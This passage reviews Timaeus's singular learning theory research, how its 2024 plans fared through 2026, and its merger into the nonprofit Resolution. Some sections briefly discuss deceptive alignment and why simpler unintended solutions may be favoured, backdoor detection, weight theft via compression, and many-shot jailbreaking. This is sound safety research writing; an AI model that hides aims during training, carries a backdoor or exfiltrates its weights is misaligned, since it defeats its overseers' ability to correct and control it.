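The closest match between the theory and a transformer came from a later experiment. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) again trained transformers on linear regression, but drew the rules from a limited set. A model can then succeed either by applying ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule, or by learning which rules are in the training set and working out which one fits the examples.

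When the number of rules is intermediate, the model behaves like ridge regression early in training and later specialises in the rules it has seen. Carroll and colleagues explain this by a changing tradeoff between loss and complexity. According to the theory, the general solution comes first because it is simpler, and the specialised solution later replaces it because its loss is lower. They tested this explanation by estimating the LLC of their transformers, and the results supported it.

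The free energy formula predicts this pattern, which matters for alignment because a general ability gave way to a narrower one as training continued. Carroll and colleagues also found a second use for trajectory PCA. They applied it jointly to a set of training runs, and the result showed the shift from the general to the specialised solution. This is a more modest use than discovering emergent behaviours. They could compare the curves with ridge regression, a known method, so it is much less likely that they were interpreting an artefact.

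### Are transitions the right thing to study?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, argued in a review of the agenda that phase transitions may be too narrow a focus and that a link from Bayesian inference to gradient descent is missing. But John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought there was a stronger case for transitions than the one in the agenda.

The transformer experiments support Kosoy's second criticism. A Bayesian account of training fits when the LLC rises, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment. But the account fails in its simple form when the LLC falls, and nobody has a theory of gradient descent to replace it.

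The evidence is less clear on the choice to focus on transitions. Dropping the requirement that they be abrupt widened the agenda, since slow stages also count. But the method can't show how much of a network's structure forms in stages. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to affect the LLC enough to stand out between plateaus. When they tested the regression model on extreme inputs, its behaviour changed several times within its second and third stages, which may reflect smaller stages that the LLC curve does not separate. It is therefore still unclear whether transitions are too infrequent, a concern raised in the agenda itself.

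## The report's plans and what became of them by December 2026

Hoogland and his co-authors made their plans before that question was answered. In February 2024 they wrote that they had "validated the basic premises" of the agenda, said they were impatient to apply the theory to central problems in alignment, and listed what they would do next.

### Six people, with money until October

Timaeus then had three core team members, two research assistants and a research lead, and it worked closely with Murfet's group in Melbourne. Lau et al. and Chen et al. had finished most or all of the work on their papers before Timaeus launched. So at most two of the report's four papers came out of Timaeus's first four months, namely Furman and Lau's study of deep linear networks and the transformer study by Hoogland et al.

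Timaeus paid well below the usual rates in AI safety and expected to lose excellent researchers in the long run as a result. It asked for money and computing power, but it was limited mainly by a shortage of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. Murfet later eased that shortage by leaving a tenured post to become the organisation's head of research.

LessWrong readers liked the post but hardly discussed it. By April 2025, the list of posts by Gietelink Oldenziel showed it with 173 points and six comments, compared with 188 points for the launch announcement and 192 for the July 2023 agenda. The comments included congratulations, a note about a broken link and a request for a reading list, but no challenge to the post's claims. Serious criticism appeared in Skalse's essay and Kosoy's review of the agenda.

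LessWrong's users also vote each year on which older posts have lasting value. According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, they nominated 671 of the 4,826 posts written in 2024, and 50 made the final selection. There is no evidence that the report was in either group.

### The promises with dates

Timaeus promised its next round of results for late May 2024. No such update appears in Timaeus' *Latest News* or among Gietelink Oldenziel's posts, and the next general progress report came in February 2025.

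Timaeus also aimed to analyse GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by the end of 2024. It partly met this goal. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a funding application from 2024, Timaeus reported limited experience of estimating the LLC in GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. But Timaeus lists no study of how GPT-2's structure forms. One obstacle is that such a study needs checkpoints from throughout training, and OpenAI published only the finished model. Timaeus and its partners later turned to the Pythia models, whose developers released such checkpoints.

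Timaeus expected to have some idea by mid-2024 whether automated circuit discovery was feasible. It wanted tools that would find where a circuit forms, identify what it does and relate it to other circuits. It does not seem to have published an answer. In February 2025, Timaeus still expected new techniques for circuit discovery "this year", and in December 2025 Hoogland gave a seminar on one such approach.

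One task from the original 2023 plan was also unfinished. The researchers had planned to sort the weights at each transition into control variables, which drive the change, and state variables, which respond to it. After the report came out, they told their first funders on Manifund that the project was "a major success" and that they would sort the weights in the next few months. There is no sign of a published result.

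### Measuring one attention head at a time

The best evidence on circuit discovery comes from refined LLCs, which George Wang, Hoogland and their colleagues published in October 2024. The ordinary LLC is a single number for a whole network on its usual data. The researchers refined it in two ways:

- To measure one attention head, they freeze every other weight and let the sampler move only the weights of that head.
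- To measure the model on one kind of data, such as code, they calculate the loss on that data instead of the usual mixture.

They applied both refinements to a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and the same design as the one in the stage experiments. Hoogland described the results in Filan's interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. Previous-token heads, induction heads and heads that memorise common sequences each had a differently shaped LLC curve over training, so an algorithm could group the heads by their curves alone. The induction heads looked alike on ordinary text, but on code their LLCs rose and diverged. On further analysis, they found that one of these heads had specialised in syntax and punctuation.

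The work also led to the discovery of a new circuit. At first, heads in both layers memorised "multigrams", which are sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps. The researchers measured refined LLCs relative to a one-layer model, which served as a reference for simple sequence prediction. After the second stage of training, these LLCs began to fall for the first layer while still rising for the second, as if information were moving from one to the other. In a few cases, the researchers confirmed that a particular multigram had moved. By disabling heads and the connections between them, they found that heads in the two layers had begun to work together on nested punctuation, where a model has to close a quotation mark before it closes the bracket around it.

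The researchers used the refined LLC to decide where to look, but they needed conventional methods to establish what the circuit was. Hoogland thought other techniques could probably group the heads too, and said "We still don't fully understand this model". A network of 3 million parameters took this much manual work, so automated discovery was not close in late 2024.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) later connected the theory to circuits in a larger language model, the billion-parameter Pythia-1B. It compares SLT measurements with the effects of intervening on circuits and reports a term-by-term correspondence, including between "pair terms" in the theory and interactions among a circuit's components. This strongly supports the idea that loss geometry reflects circuits, but it does not provide a tool that finds and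 explains them unaided.

### The new agenda and the Occam gap

Timaeus had promised to outline its wider agenda "in the coming months", and did so about a year later, in February 2025, in the position paper *You Are What You Eat*. The paper's central idea is that patterns in the training data shape the loss landscape, which shapes the path of training, which in turn determines the algorithms the model ends up with. Developers already align models mainly by choosing training data, such as examples of preferred answers. If this is right, SLT could help them predict how a given choice of data will affect the model's internals.

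The paper also absorbed a planned project on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. Hoogland later described this part as work on the "Occam gap". The free energy formula shows why simplicity could be a problem. Suppose an intended solution and an unintended one fit the training data equally well, but the unintended one has a λ that is lower by 2. The loss terms cancel, and the leading terms that remain give odds of n² in favour of the unintended solution, or a million to one after 1,000 samples. More data of the same kind increases those odds. Data on which the two solutions differ would help, because the difference in loss then grows in proportion to n. This result is about Bayesian learning, so it applies to real training only to the extent that real training resembles Bayesian learning.

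### Susceptibilities and anomaly detection

The report used "structural generalization" to mean studying which internal structures are involved when a model's predictions change with its inputs. Timaeus expected this research to need new theory and eventually lead to mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a model produces its output through an unusual internal mechanism. In the interview with Filan recorded in October 2024, Hoogland said this work was just starting.

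Its main product so far is the susceptibility, which measures how a part of a model responds to a small change in the data. Take a quantity φ for one attention head, such as the extra loss when the sampler disturbs that head's weights. Now shift the data slightly towards code. Let h be the size of the shift and ΔL the loss on code minus the loss on the original data. The posterior weights are proportional to the prior times e^(−nβ(L + hΔL)), and differentiating the average of φ with respect to h at h = 0 gives

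rate of change of average φ = −nβ · Cov(φ, ΔL)

where Cov is the covariance over the sampled parameters. Papers may divide by the constant nβ. If the disturbances that raise φ also hurt the model more on code than on other text, the covariance is positive. Shifting the data towards code then holds the head closer to its current setting, which suggests that the head matters for code. Researchers can calculate this from samples around the original model without retraining it on the new mixture.

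Baker and colleagues introduced the method in *Structural Inference* in April 2025. They again used a transformer with 3 million parameters and arranged the susceptibilities in a table, with network components along one side and kinds of data along the other. Patterns in the table separated the induction heads from the multigram heads. Like most of Timaeus's early experiments, this checked the method against known structure. In August 2025, Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities to study a small language model over the course of training and found a previously unknown structure that deals with runs of spaces.

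Anomaly detection has advanced mostly through other people's work. The 2024 funding application included a project to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. In a closing statement in August 2026, Hoogland wrote for Timaeus that it had not built a detector. However, someone else had independently detected backdoors with the Bayesian influence function, a related tool that Timaeus researchers published in September 2025. The function estimates how much one example affects another from the covariance between a model's losses on them. The report's forecast was therefore roughly right about the tools.

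Timaeus has also begun using its measurements to choose training data. In its 2023 application on Manifund, the team expected "concrete new techniques for AI alignment within the next two years", or by about August 2025. *Patterning* (January 2026) comes closest, with a method for shaping what a model learns by controlling its data. Timaeus is applying this line of work to biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training.

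### Programs as geometry

The report's other long-term programme, the "geometry of program synthesis", concerns inductive bias, a learner's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that also fit the data. Timaeus expected the programme to improve the theory of goal-directedness and power-seeking in AI systems.

In April 2025, Murfet and William Troiani published *Programs as Singularities*, which represents Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program, as critical points of a smooth function. Researchers can then study how a program's structure appears in the geometry around its point. Timaeus's most ambitious hope was to read features such as recursion and error correction directly from a loss landscape.

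That is far from explaining why a trained system would pursue goals or seek power, and Timaeus's list of publications up to January 2026 includes no theory that explains this. Its January 2026 study of reinforcement learning is closer to the subject because it deals with agents that learn from rewards, but it is about stages of learning. Timaeus had called both long-term programmes multi-year efforts, so the lack of a theory after less than three years doesn't refute the forecast.

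### The projects with the UK AI Security Institute

In February 2025, Timaeus was working on two applications with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Timaeus planned to finish its initial work on both by April.

The first, "singular psychometrics", was meant to distinguish models that get the same score on a test in different ways, such as by memorising the answers or by learning the skill. Hoogland had reason to think the LLC could help, because in several small experiments it rose with the amount a model had memorised. Gradient Institute's *Analysis Tools for Singular Psychometrics* contains code for relating loss to LLC across Pythia models, and a citation for a 2025 paper called *Psychometrics for Pythia*. Timaeus never published the project. Hoogland explained in August 2026 that it had become less valuable because other researchers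 had independently taken up some of its key ideas, such as item response theory, which infers ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

The second project was about weight exfiltration, the theft of a model's parameters. A thief who can compress a model has less data to smuggle out, so the researchers wanted to know the theoretical limits of compression. This work led to a paper, *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, in October 2025, about six months after the target date. In the Pythia models, LLC estimates closely tracked how well the models could withstand compression, which is useful evidence that the LLC measures something real in language models. In his closing statement, Hoogland mentions the paper but no finding about theft.

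Some of the results are missing because Timaeus lacked money. It had asked for $670,000 for four safety projects and received $80,680. It dropped the project on many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of a model misbehaving, but later studied related questions.

In February 2025 Timaeus also made bolder forecasts. It planned to scale its methods to tens of billions of parameters, possibly hundreds of billions, and hoped to show concrete safety improvements for frontier models within six to twelve months. In mid-2026 its founders still described its applications as being at "billion-parameter scale". They also wrote that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how deep learning works at the frontier, which by implication included Timaeus.

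### From Timaeus to Resolution

Timaeus's funding grew much faster than these results alone would suggest. It began with four people and about $145,000. By February 2025 it had eight people and around $2.5 million for the year. The main grants in Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), together with the money for the four projects, were as follows:

| Year | Funder | Amount |
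|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Donors on Manifund | $143,000 |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund, for the four projects | $80,680 |
| 2025 | Coefficient Giving | $2 million and $1.5 million |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to the merged organisation | up to $160 million |

In June 2026, Timaeus merged with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team to form a new nonprofit, Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, leads the nonprofit's research. Two weeks later, the founders renamed it Resolution because a formal verification startup was already called Sequent (*We're changing our name*). The new name refers to the resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that Watanabe's proofs rely on.

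The founders of Resolution believe that superintelligence may arrive within a few years and that alignment may not be ready. They want to bet on a range of theoretical and experimental approaches, and they expect AI systems to do much of the research. That requires a lot of computing power, and security good enough that AI companies will share their best models. A big organisation can spread those costs over many projects. It would also let researchers in different areas talk regularly. The founders argue that if separate organisations shared ideas only every six months, they would do so very few times before superintelligence arrived.

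They also gave a scientific reason. SLT might show developers which "knobs" to turn and when to intervene in training, but not what behaviour to aim for. Research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, could supply that target. This gives SLT a more limited role than the 2024 report might suggest, since every research priority there was an application of the theory.

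Resolution has $108 million of the $160 million as a base. The other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs. Resolution aims for 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028.

### How outsiders judged the bet

Funders have mostly praised the team and been more cautious about the theory. Adam Gleave, the head of the research organisation FAR.AI, was impressed in 2024 by how well Timaeus had carried out its plans. But he had not evaluated the research in depth, and he was wary of SLT because other elegant theories had explained little about real networks. His example was the neural tangent kernel, which treats very wide networks as almost linear in their parameters. He expected Timaeus to notice and change course if SLT proved a dead end. Gleave disclosed that he was an informal adviser to Timaeus and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's offices.

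Richardson, in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025), reviewed the first grant for Manifund, describing the review as his low-confidence opinions. He called the agenda "big if true" and thought the strong version might well be false. He also thought Timaeus had validated the importance of phase transitions and shown that the agenda was worth pursuing. The claim about phase transitions goes too far, since the stages in transformers need not be phase transitions in the theory's sense.

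To estimate the grant's success, Manifund later credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divided this by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023, which gave a 53-fold return. This figure reflects how much a later funder was willing to pay and doesn't measure any improvement in AI safety. The 20% is a guess, and Manifund used the result in *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*, an appeal for donations to its own grant programme.

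The field has grown beyond Timaeus. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on the subject full-time. Hoogland or Murfet is an author of five of the twelve outputs it lists. Several of the others study training without SLT, so the idea of studying how structure forms during training has spread further than SLT itself. Gleave had already credited Timaeus with helping to popularise that idea.

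The harder objection to a theoretical agenda is that it may take too long. Resolution's answer is to automate research, using proofs and experiments to filter out false progress. But its founders cite *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, on the risks of this approach, and they are not confident that it will work in time. Much of the work requires judging which definitions and experiments are worth pursuing, and the founders expect some of an AI system's mistakes in those judgments to be very hard to catch, even if the system is not trying to deceive anyone.
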